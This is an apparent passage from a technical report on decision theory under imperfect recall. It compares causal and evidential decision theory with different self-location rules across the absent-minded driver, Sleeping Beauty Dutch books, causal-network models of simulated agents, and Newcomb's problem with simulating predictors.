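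Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is CDT with SIA weights. For any p, the unnormalised advantage of continuing is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the ex ante payoff (own calculation).

Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and do not choose between them. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to an earlier version of their paper, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1996) call the analysis unsound. They maintain that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but no inconsistency. The causal calculation supports their view in this example, since a driver who changes one choice at a time can carry out the best plan.

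### Stable policies that are far from optimal

The converse of the theorem is false. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, showed this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. The driver should continue at both exits and get 2. But if his policy is always to leave, he knows that he is at the first exit, where leaving gets him 1. If he continues, he expects to follow his policy at the second exit and get 0. Leaving is therefore better, so the policy is stable.

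The ex ante payoff is 1 − p + 2p², with a slope of 4p − 1. The slope is negative at p = 0, so a driver who always leaves would lower his payoff by continuing slightly more often, although always continuing would double it. The slope is zero at p = 1/4, so that policy is also stable, even though its payoff of 0.875 is the lowest of any policy (own calculation).

Dai thinks this makes CDT with SIA implausible as an account of rational choice. A small change to Newcomb's problem has the same effect (own example), so the difficulty is not limited to the driver's payoffs, which might seem contrived. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations and fills the box only if both take one box. The ex ante utility in dollars is then 1,000(1 − q) + 1,000,000q², and always one-boxing is best. But an agent that always takes both boxes has no reason to stop. If it is one of the simulations, the other will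 take both boxes and the real box will stay empty whatever it does. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. It therefore keeps taking both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Taylor compares the agent's occasions for acting to players in a game who all want the same thing. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and players with a common goal can be stuck in a poor equilibrium. Similarly, CDT with SIA weights lets an agent keep to the best policy once it has it, but gives it no reason to switch to that policy from a worse stable one.

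### Evidential decision theory and the self-sampling assumption

If an evidential agent deviates, its act is evidence that its copies deviate too. Caspar Oesterheld showed in a comment on Taylor's post that a counterpart of the theorem holds for such agents if they use a different rule to form beliefs about where they are.

The rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The agent first gives each whole history h its ordinary probability, given that the observation o occurs in it at least once. It then divides that probability equally among the k(h) occasions in h on which it observes o. Let P(h | a) be the probability of h if the agent responds to o with a and leaves the rest of its policy unchanged, and let P(o) be the probability that o occurs at all. The expected utility of a is then

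Σ k(h) · [P(h | a) / (k(h) · P(o))] · U(h), summed over the histories h that contain o

The two factors of k(h) cancel. P(o) is the same for every a, because the agent's response to o cannot affect whether o occurs for the first time. The histories without o do not depend on a either. So the response with the highest expected utility is also best ex ante, given the rest of the policy. The response a can be a set of action probabilities.

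This result is stronger than the causal one in problems with a single observation. An absent-minded driver who follows EDT with SSA maximises 4p − 3p² directly and continues with probability 2/3. With Dai's payoffs he always continues, and he cannot settle on an inferior policy.

Dai said that dividing the probabilities among the occasions and then adding them up again does nothing. Oesterheld agreed that this step has no mathematical purpose and serves only to give an EDT agent beliefs about its location, which the theory traditionally requires. Dai also noticed that the probabilities in the original formula did not add up to 1, and Oesterheld corrected the formula.

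Exchanging the two rules spoils both results. An agent that combines EDT with SIA counts its copies twice, once in the weights and again when it assumes that they all act alike. An agent that combines CDT with SSA doesn't count them at all. For the original driver, the four combinations lead to these policies (own calculation):

| Combination | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff ex ante |
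|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| EDT with SSA | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| CDT with SSA | 74.3% | 1.316 |
| EDT with SIA | 52.8% | 1.275 |

(The 52.8% differs from the 4/9 that Piccione and Rubinstein's review permits, because here the driver's beliefs about his location change along with p.)

The losses are small in this example, but a bookmaker can make them certain. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier awakening. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. Philosophers who defend these answers are called "thirders" and "halfers". In a Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock, Beauty is offered a bet before she goes to sleep that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she is offered another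 that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses 5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails.

A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair and would accept them all if the bookmaker made them slightly more generous. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the second bet because she would make it twice on tails, so its value is ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses it, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

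*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers and accepts Rachael Briggs's point that only halfers who follow CDT are vulnerable. It concludes that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty. A thirder can reply that halfers need EDT to compensate for a mistaken probability. The bets test a decision theory and a rule for beliefs together, so they don't show which of the two is at fault when a combination loses.

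### Conitzer's counterexample

Briggs argued that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both safe from Dutch books. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructed a Dutch book against halfers who follow EDT. The Dutch book depends on Beauty's decision in one situation being evidence about her decision in another that looks different but is otherwise equivalent.

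Beauty now always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she accepts every bet, these are the results in the four equally likely cases.

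| Monday | Tuesday | First bet | Second bet, in total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +18 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +18 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet is worth 1 on average, so Beauty accepts it under either theory. Suppose that she then wakes in a white room. Only the last row is impossible, and each of the other three contains one white awakening out of two. Thirders and halfers therefore agree that each has a probability of 1/3. Under CDT the second bet pays 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average and costs 24, so she refuses it. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is evidence that she also accepts in a black one, and the bet is worth

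2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts it, and by the same reasoning she accepts it in a black room too, so she is certain to lose 2.

Before the experiment, a plan to accept the second bet has an expected loss of 3. The bet looks good to her in the white room because she has ruled out the last row, in which accepting in a black room loses 24. She counts the profits that her other self makes in black rooms but not all the losses. Conitzer blames EDT, since nobody disputes the probabilities of 1/3.

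Oesterheld's theorem avoids this result by stipulating that the response to one observation changes while the rest of the policy stays fixed, so a decision in a white room carries no information about decisions in black rooms. He acknowledged this limitation in a later comment, citing Conitzer. The colour has no bearing on the bet, though an evidential decision theorist could defend the stipulation by saying that the rooms are different situations. Conitzer adds that we could give Beauty a brain scan showing that colour has no influence on how she decides. It would then be odd for Beauty, who follows EDT, to ignore the correlation, since the theory recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a twin because of similar correlations.

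Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. If both follow EDT, they lose money in the same way. He admits that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when two people share it, though these two have the same preferences.

### Which copies can coordinate

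Demski at first summarised the results of Taylor and Oesterheld as showing that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA, and an early version of updateless decision theory are equivalent. Dai objected that the theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's copies, and Demski accepted the correction.

| | Copies with the same observation | Copies with different observations |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | Not coordinated | Not coordinated |
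| EDT with SSA | Coordinated | Not coordinated |
| Choosing the whole policy ex ante | Coordinated | Coordinated |

The first two rows differ on Dai's driver example. The second and third differ when a memoryless agent wakes once in a red room and once in a blue room, and can press a button in each. It gets 2 if it presses both buttons, 1 if it presses neither and 0 if it presses only one. If its policy is never to press, EDT with SSA treats its response in the other room as fixed, so pressing in one room would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. An agent that chose its whole policy in advance would press both buttons (own example).

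The early version of updateless decision theory belongs between the last two rows. It chooses a response to the current observation without conditioning on that observation. Dai thinks it can probably coordinate some copies with different observations, while other copies need the later version, which chooses a whole policy.

Dai also suggested that EDT's problem is that it conditions on the observation, which at best is wasted effort and at worst prevents copies that see different things from coordinating. Conitzer's example supports this, because Beauty goes wrong by letting her decision cover both rooms after discarding a history that matters for one of them. If she kept all four histories, she would see that accepting the second bet loses 3 on average, and would refuse. Oesterheld replied that he saw no evidential way of coordinating across observations, because an agent can prefer different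 policies given different observations. In his view, consistent preferences over whole policies require the ex ante perspective.

However, finding the ex ante optimal policy can be difficult. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the same three approaches in problems where a single player forgets, and count being simulated as one way this happens. They show that finding the ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, as is finding a policy that is stable under EDT with SSA. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

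A policy is stable under CDT with SIA exactly when it passes a standard test for a local maximum, so a program can search for one by repeatedly making small improvements. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) confirms that at least one such policy always exists. Even this search can be slow when it must be very precise, and it may end at a policy like the driver's policy of always leaving at the first exit.

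## Simulation uncertainty inside a causal network

An agent in one of Taylor's environments can doubt whether it is real, which Demski's networks don't allow. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the 2019 post in which he gave up his equivalence claim, Demski asked how to represent a memoryless Cartesian environment as a Bayesian network, and whether his theorem would still apply there, so that EDT and CDT would agree.

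He thought such a network was possible, but found it "very awkward and dissatisfying" for transparent Newcomb.

A network can represent these environments if there is a limit on how many times the agent acts. The two rules then agree if the agent knows its own policy. The closest published networks represent the environment, but not the agent's uncertainty about its place in that environment.

### Published networks for forgetful agents

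These networks are influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with nodes for decisions and utilities. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) converts game trees into such diagrams. Normally, all the points that a player cannot tell apart become a single decision node. This doesn't work for the absent-minded driver, because a node has only one value, so he would have to do the same thing at both exits. The paper therefore uses one node for his strategy, with arrows to two more nodes, one for his action at each exit.

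In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) represent the driver as a mechanised network. One decision rule has arrows to both exits, and each arrow stands for a separate random draw from that rule. They call an agent absent-minded if one of its decision rules has arrows to more than one decision. The definition also covers agents with a memoryless policy, such as Taylor's.

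The driver can expect a higher payoff if he draws separately at each exit. If he leaves with probability 1/3 at each one, his expected payoff is 4/3. Fox and colleagues show that he can expect at most 1 if he randomises only once, at the start, and then takes the same action at both exits.

One can use these graphs to calculate the value of a policy before the drive begins. But a driver at an exit can't use them to evaluate leaving now, because the graphs have no variable for which exit he is at. CDT requires him to intervene on his current action, but he doesn't know which node that is.

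### A node for the agent's own slot

The following network adds the missing variable (own construction). Suppose the agent acts at most N times, and call each possible occasion a slot. The variables describe the situation from the agent's point of view:

- My slot, J, is equally likely to be any of the N slots. It has no parents.
- My policy, M, has no parents either. Every copy of the agent follows it.
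- My state, S, is the state of the environment when slot J begins. Its parents are J and M, because copies in earlier slots have already acted on the policy.
- My observation, O, depends only on S. If the run has ended before slot J, the observation is blank.
- My action, A, has O and M as parents.
- The utility, U, has S, A and M as parents, because copies in later slots act on the policy after me.

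In arrows:

J → S ← M

S → O → A ← M

S → U ← A, and M → U

The network above puts everything before my action into S and everything after it into U to avoid a cycle. A more natural graph would give every slot its own nodes, as the published graphs do, and connect "my action" to them. In that graph, my action could be the action in slot 1, which influences the observation in slot 2. That observation could be mine, and my observation influences my action. The arrows form this loop even though no run of the environment follows it.

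### How the SIA weights arise

Each slot is mine with probability 1/N. The probability that my state is s is therefore the average, over all slots, of the probability that the environment is in s in that slot. Adding up those probabilities gives F(s), the expected number of times that s occurs, so for any state in which the agent acts,

P(S=s | M=π) = F(s) / N

The agent then conditions on its observation o. The factor 1/N cancels:

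P(S=s | O=o, M=π) = F(s) / Σ F(s′), summed over the states s′ in which the agent observes o

These are the SIA weights. Extra slots that are always blank make no difference to them.

The values also match Taylor's. Given S=s, A=a and M=π, the expected utility is Q(s, a), because only the current action changes and every other copy follows π. The expected utility of a under CDT is therefore the weighted average of Q(s, a) over s. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* defines CDT's values the same way.

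My action has only two parents, O and M. If the agent knows both, the observed-parents result applies, and for every action with positive probability

E[U | A=a, O=o, M=π] = E[U | do(A=a), O=o, M=π]

So an agent that knows its policy gets the same values from EDT and CDT. As before, EDT needs every action to have a small minimum probability. Neither rule can condition on an observation that has probability zero in the network under that policy.

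### Where the assumption about self-location enters

SIA is built into the network, because J is independent of what happens in the run and may fall on a blank slot. The derivation therefore doesn't prove that SIA is correct.

The Sleeping Beauty problem is an example. Let the slots be Monday and Tuesday, and let Tuesday be blank if the coin lands heads. The four combinations of coin and day are equally likely, and waking up rules out heads on Tuesday, so heads has probability 1/3. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) draws a causal graph of this kind, in which the coin and the day determine whether Beauty is awake. It argues that people disagree mainly because some treat the awakening and the day as separate variables, which leads to 1/3, and others don't, which leads to 1/2. Milano (2020), in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that a standard Bayesian model can represent the problem and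 that the answer of 1/3 then satisfies the usual principles of rationality.

A halfer can object that nobody ever observes a blank. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) defends the update by introducing an outsider, Prince Probability, who might meet Beauty and who changes his forecast if he does. The prince clearly learns something from the meeting, but he could also have learned that there was no meeting. Beauty could not have noticed that she was asleep, so a halfer need not accept the comparison.

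One could try to build SSA into the network instead, by choosing J only from the slots that the agent uses. In Sleeping Beauty, this gives heads a probability of 1/2. For the absent-minded driver, it creates a cycle, because leaving at the first exit makes the second slot blank. My action would then influence J, which influences my state and observation, which in turn influence my action. SIA is therefore easier to represent in a causal network of this type, but this practical advantage gives us little reason to believe SIA.

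### Newcomb's problem with one copy

In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, slot 1 is the simulation and slot 2 is the real choice. The agent uses both slots and sees the same thing in each, so J still gives each slot a probability of one half after the observation. Suppose the agent knows that its policy is to take one box with probability 0.99. These are its possible states and the expected winnings from each action in them. These figures and the rest in this section were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

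| My state | Probability | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50% | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| Real choice, box full | 49.5% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Real choice, box empty | 0.5% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average | | $995,005 | $495,505 |

In the first row, my action determines the content of the box, and the real agent then chooses according to the policy. In the other two rows, an earlier copy has already determined the content.

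Under both EDT and CDT, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The two rules also agreed when the mixed-strategy theorem applied to the ordinary network for Newcomb's problem, but there they favored two-boxing. An agent that knows its policy still gets no evidence from its action about what its copy does. It takes one box because doing so might cause that box to be filled.

### The absent-minded driver

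The driver's problem is a better test of the network because his second slot is sometimes blank. Suppose he knows that he continues with probability 2/3 at each exit.

1. Slot 1 is his with probability 1/2, and he always uses it.
2. Slot 2 is his with probability 1/2, and he reaches it two-thirds of the time. That gives probability 1/3 to being at the second exit and 1/6 to a blank.
3. He sees an exit, so he excludes the blank. The remaining probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, become 3/5 and 2/5.

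These are the SIA weights from before, so leaving and continuing are again worth 1.6 each. Both rules make him indifferent, so the best plan is stable.

If he instead knows that he continues half the time, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Leaving is worth 1.33 and continuing is worth 2, so he should continue under both rules, and his policy is not stable.

### Doubt about a certain observation

The same network provides the kind of uncertainty Demski was looking for. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full box conditions on O and becomes certain of what it sees, but S can still be either the simulation or the real choice. If the agent knows that it takes one box with probability 0.99 when the box is full and takes both when it is empty, one-boxing is worth about $1,000,005 and two-boxing about $498,487 under both rules. Without the possibility of being simulated, both rules recommended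 two-boxing.

In XOR blackmail, suppose the predictor decides whether to send the real letter by simulating the agent reading one. The risk of disaster is again 1%, and the agent knows that it refuses except for a 1% chance of exploring. When it reads a letter, it is then about 98% confident that it is in the simulation. Under both rules, the value of paying is about $29 lower than that of refusing, so both recommend refusing.

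EDT and CDT agree because the simulated agent and the real one explore independently. The predictor learns the policy but can't foresee the real agent's exploration step. If both copies used the same random number, that number would be another parent of the real agent's action and would also influence whether the real letter arrives. EDT would then value paying at about −$6,020 and refusing at about −$19,802, so it would recommend paying, while CDT would still recommend refusing.

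The network therefore restores the equivalence only for predictors whose copies randomise separately. Fox and colleagues represent a shared source of randomness with an extra node that points to all the agent's decisions, but this node would violate implementability here. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* also assumes that actions at different times are independent given the policies, and reports that its results need this assumption.

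### Whether the arrows are causal

"My action" refers to one physical event in the simulation and another in the real choice. The simulated action affects the money by determining what is in the box, while the real action affects it by collecting what is there. The arrow from A to U represents both effects, so it is disputable whether the graph is a causal network.

An experiment could test that arrow. In each run, an experimenter picks a slot at random, ignores the run if the slot is blank or has a different observation, and otherwise forces one action there. The policy determines what happens in the other slots. In Newcomb's problem, the runs with forced one-boxing would win $499,500 more on average, as the network predicts, so the arrow passes a version of the randomised trial that MacDermott and colleagues proposed for CDT.

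The node J is harder to defend. An experimenter can decide which slot to interfere with, but nobody can decide which slot is mine. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes a pure form of uncertainty about one's location, in which every candidate is completely described and the only open question is which one you are. Nobody can state this uncertainty from the outside, whereas an observer could share an ordinary uncertainty, such as someone's uncertainty about what time they woke up. The driver's uncertainty about how far he has driven seems ordinary in this sense while he is on the road. But once we have completely described the simulated choice and the real choice, no physical fact remains for J to represent.

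CDT intervenes only on the action and needs only probabilities from J. These seem enough to calculate CDT's recommendations. Someone who requires every arrow in a causal network to represent a physical influence should reject the arrow from J to S and regard the graph as a Bayesian network with one causal part.

It is also unclear how an agent would learn the network from experience, since a simulated agent never reports back. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski suggests that the real agent nevertheless has the data it needs. It can run itself on the observation of a full box to find out what it would do, then check whether the box is empty in the rounds where it would take both boxes. He had not found a way to turn this into a working learning procedure.

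### Unlimited numbers of copies

Taylor requires only that the expected number of rounds is finite, so an environment may have no maximum number of rounds. For example, a game that ends with probability one half after each round lasts two rounds on average but could last for any number. No probability distribution can give equal weight to infinitely many slots.

One can stop the game after N slots and let N increase. If every round looks the same, the agent's probability of being in the first round is 50.05% with ten slots and approaches the SIA value of 50%. The weights always converge this way when the expected number of rounds is finite. However, the agent's initial probability that its slot is blank has to rise with N, from about 80% with ten slots to 99.8% with a thousand. There is no network for the limit itself.

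Giving the slots unequal probabilities would solve this problem but spoil the results. If the first slot were twice as likely to be the driver's as the second, then under the best plan he would be 75% confident of being at the first exit. Continuing would be worth 1.75 and leaving 1, so he would abandon the plan.

### Known and unknown policies

When the agent knows its policy, the two rules agree, but its action is no longer evidence about what its copies do. EDT can then no longer coordinate the copies, and some bad policies are still stable. In Dai's version of the driver's problem, the best policy is to always continue. But if a driver knows that he continues only 1% of the time, both rules value leaving at about 0.99 and continuing at about 0.04, so he keeps leaving.

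If he doesn't know his policy, the node M is an unobserved parent of his action, and there is an open back-door path from A through M to U. Suppose that before seeing an exit he is 90% confident that he continues 1% of the time, and gives the remaining 10% to a policy of continuing 99% of the time. The expected payoffs at an exit are:

| | Leave | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| EDT | 0.99 | 1.90 |

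Continuing is strong evidence for the second policy, and therefore for continuing at the other exit too. EDT recommends continuing, and CDT recommends leaving.

EDT gives the better advice here, but an agent can't rely on this. Since M is a node in the network, a driver with the original payoffs could compare policies by conditioning on each one and on seeing an exit. This is EDT with SIA weights, under which continuing with probability 52.8% is worth 1.67 and the ex ante optimal policy is worth 1.6. A comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* points out that, in general, other policies can look better than the optimal one after an observation. A driver who compares policies before conditioning on the exit avoids the mistake, but he no longer needs J, because he is calculating the ex ante optimal policy.

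The choice between EDT and CDT may affect which weights an agent should use. Schwarz discusses a Sleeping Beauty case in which Beauty chooses a rule for updating her beliefs. She can be confident that, after tails, she adopts the same rule on both days, so the best rule may depend on whether she evaluates her choice causally or evidentially. The SIA weights in this network come from fixing J's probabilities in advance, so the network can't help her choose a rule.

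## When an agent should suspect that it is simulated

An agent that might be the predictor's simulation can follow CDT and still take one box. Whether it should take seriously the possibility that it is simulated depends on how the predictor works. Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor needs only statistics about groups of people, and that CDT then rightly recommends taking both boxes. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts, and that CDT then recommends taking one box.

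### Prediction from statistics

In Neal's concrete scenarios, the predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts such as their education, birthplace or brain volume, and knows roughly what share of each category takes one box. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. A predictor that always predicts each category's majority choice is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and a random 13.9% of the first, it is right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

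Neal made up these shares to illustrate the method, but he also discusses a real experiment from 1992. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their answers to earlier questions. Supposedly, 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. There was no such program, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. But they are far above 50.05%, the accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one box.

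Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, so Neal's predictor collects its data by lying. It tells a sample of people that it has a certain accuracy, watches what they choose, and works out how accurately it could have predicted their choices. If it claimed too much, it tries again with new people and a lower figure until the claim matches the result. It can then truthfully tell later participants how accurate it is.

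A participant also knows things about herself that might make the predictor's general accuracy irrelevant to her. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no more evidence about the prediction, so under EDT she should take both boxes. Neal calculates what she should believe when she knows less, assuming the predictor is right 70% of the time. If nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another, she should be 70% confident that it has predicted her choice correctly. If she knows that only 20% of people are in her category, this falls to 63.1% in one of his examples.

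In a less favourable example, she has definite opinions about how each category chooses. She is 76.9% confident that the prediction is correct if she takes one box, but only 28.7% confident if she takes both. One-boxing still raises the probability of a full box from 71.3% to 76.9%, and EDT favours it by about $55,000 (own calculation). So CDT and EDT can disagree without exotic technology, although the philosopher Arif Ahmed had written that no real person would ever face Newcomb's problem.

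### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal begins with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke. He then changes the story so that everyone enjoys smoking and knows the facts, and the lesion works by influencing which decision rule people use. A desire to smoke no longer reveals the lesion before one decides, so the tickle defence is unavailable, but Neal thinks one should still smoke.

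His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants know that, say, 80% make the same choice, but not which choice it is. A participant who considers herself typical is 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does, so EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000 (own calculation). But within any population, either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The argument from wealth therefore fails here, and Neal thinks the same causal reasoning applies when the prediction is personal.

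Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Whatever explains its accuracy, a participant who knew the full explanation would do better by taking both boxes, so Neal concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know it.

The impersonal case is a useful test for anyone who one-boxes because one-boxers are rich, but it doesn't settle the personal case. In the town, one-boxers do leave richer on average than two-boxers. An evidential decision theorist can also reject the last step because it assumes CDT's way of comparing acts, as does the argument about the friend who has seen inside the box.

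### The simulated participant

Neal thinks statistics cannot make a predictor 99.99% accurate. A person's choice may depend on whether she happens to remember something while deliberating, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee this, the predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal thinks a close one is probably possible in principle.

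He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and its thoughts would not reveal that it was a simulation. Scott Aaronson made the same basic argument in 2005 and Neal in 2006. David Lewis had suggested in 1979 that someone could predict his choice by making a replica of him, but did not consider that he might be the replica.

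If the simulation wants the real participant to have the money, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Real; simulation took one box | Real; simulation took both | Simulated; real participant will take one box | Simulated; real participant will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates. If the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500, as in Taylor's model, regardless of how accurate the simulation is. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. For a highly accurate predictor, this is nearly twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts what the choice indicates about the other copy.

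One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the participant isn't sure that she is choosing after the prediction. Neal accepts this as a possible reading, and says it would make a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor impossible.

### The credence needed for one-boxing

The participant doesn't need to think it likely that she is simulated. Let c be her credence that she is the simulation whose choice fixes the prediction. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is and loses $1,000 if she isn't, so CDT recommends one box when

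c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

This requires c to be above 1/1001, or about 0.1% (own calculation, as are the other figures under this heading).

| Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of one-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$499.50 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 1% | $9,010 |
| 10% | $99,100 |
| 50% | $499,500 |

Several doubts can lower the credence or the value of acting on it. Let s be the probability that the predictor runs one simulation and follows its choice, and m the probability that such a simulation would have the same evidence as the participant. Let k be the value that the simulation puts on a dollar for the real participant, where 1 is the value that the real participant puts on it. With SIA weights, CDT recommends one box if

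s × m × k > 1/1000

If all three numbers are 10%, the two choices are equally good. A person could therefore seriously doubt each assumption and still have reason to take one box.

This makes Neal's verdict on statistical predictors easier to overturn. He sets aside participants who only suspect that the predictor uses simulation. But if a participant grants the other two assumptions, assigning a probability of just over one in a thousand to simulation is enough to change CDT's recommendation. People today can reasonably assign a lower probability than that, because nobody has the technology to simulate a person's thoughts. Someone facing a mysterious predictor with an almost perfect record might not be justified in doing so.

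### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run three of them and predict whatever the majority chooses. Neal supposes that the real participant and all three simulations randomise separately, each taking one box with probability p. At least two simulations take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real participant's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p)

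The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when the probability p of taking one box is about 0.99983. Taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times therefore earns eight cents more on average than always taking one. The occasional extra $1,000 adds about 17 cents to the average, and the risk that at least two simulations take both boxes subtracts about 8 cents (own calculation).

The participant reaches the same answer while choosing. She has a one-quarter chance of being real. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is

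¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at the best value of p. Two-boxing looks better if she considers a slightly higher p, and one-boxing looks better if she considers a slightly lower p, so the policy is stable. EDT and CDT agree because she already knows p. Neal takes the eight cents as evidence against the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice.

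However, the advantage is also zero when p is about 0.00017, and negative below that. Always taking both boxes is therefore stable too, as it was with the predictor that runs two simulations (own calculation).

### Whether an accurate predictor must simulate

Neal's own method shows that high accuracy doesn't always require a simulation. In another of his examples, a tenth of people are in a category where 40% take one box, and everyone else takes both. If the predictor predicts one-boxing for 94.1% of the people in this category and two-boxing for everyone else, it correctly predicts 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers. If only one person in 6,000 were in the category, the same method could correctly predict about 99.99% of each group (own calculation), which is the accuracy at which Neal says simulation seems necessary.

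In that population, only one person in 15,000 would take one box. Neal's claim is more plausible where both choices are common, as they were in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. The predictor would then need to sort people into categories in which nearly everyone chose alike, and people who hesitate would be hard to place. This is a claim about human psychology, and a population with firm habits could be a counterexample. A record of 99.99% is therefore evidence of simulation, but its strength depends on how much people vary and how often they take each option.

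### Whether the simulation would have the same evidence

Someone who rejects functionalism may think that simulations have no experiences, and so conclude that she is real because she is conscious. Neal says she should treat a predictor that runs an unconscious simulation like one that uses statistics. But if she is sure that the predictor simulates her and that a conscious simulation would share her concern for the money, one-boxing is better unless she is more than 99.9% confident that simulations are unconscious (own calculation).

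The simulation must be both conscious and unable to tell that it is a simulation. If it noticed flaws in its surroundings, it could take one box while the real participant, who saw no flaws, took both. Neal points out that the predictor would then not be very accurate. If the predictor works by simulation, high accuracy is therefore some evidence that the simulation and the participant have similar experiences.

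### Whether the simulation cares about the money

A simulation probably stops existing soon after it chooses, and never receives any money. If it cares only about itself, its choice doesn't matter to it. The participant should then choose as if she were real, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real participant and doesn't know that it is a simulation. He also argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future either. Most people would probably care enough, since at even odds of being simulated, k only needs to be slightly above a thousandth. But an agent could be indifferent, and CDT doesn't rule out such preferences.

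In the twin prisoner's dilemma, uncertainty about which twin it is does not help a selfish CDT agent. Suppose the twins are copies of a deterministic program, in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000.

A copy may not know which room it is in, but finding out would not help, because in either room its act has no causal effect on what it receives from the other copy. CDT therefore recommends taking the $1,000. If a copy is 99% confident that the other will take the $1,000, CDT values sending the money at $10,000. But a copy that sends the money is certain to receive $1,000,000, so it should not expect the $10,000 that CDT uses to compare the acts. Small differences between the copies would weaken the correlation between their acts without necessarily removing it, and CDT would ignore any correlation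 that remained.

This gives good reason to doubt that uncertainty about one's identity can rescue CDT in general. Such uncertainty helps in Newcomb's problem because the simulation's act causes something the agent wants. It doesn't help in the selfish twins' case, because sending the money benefits only the other copy, and neither copy cares about the other. If each copy valued a dollar for the other at more than a thousandth of a dollar for itself, CDT would recommend sending the money (own calculation).

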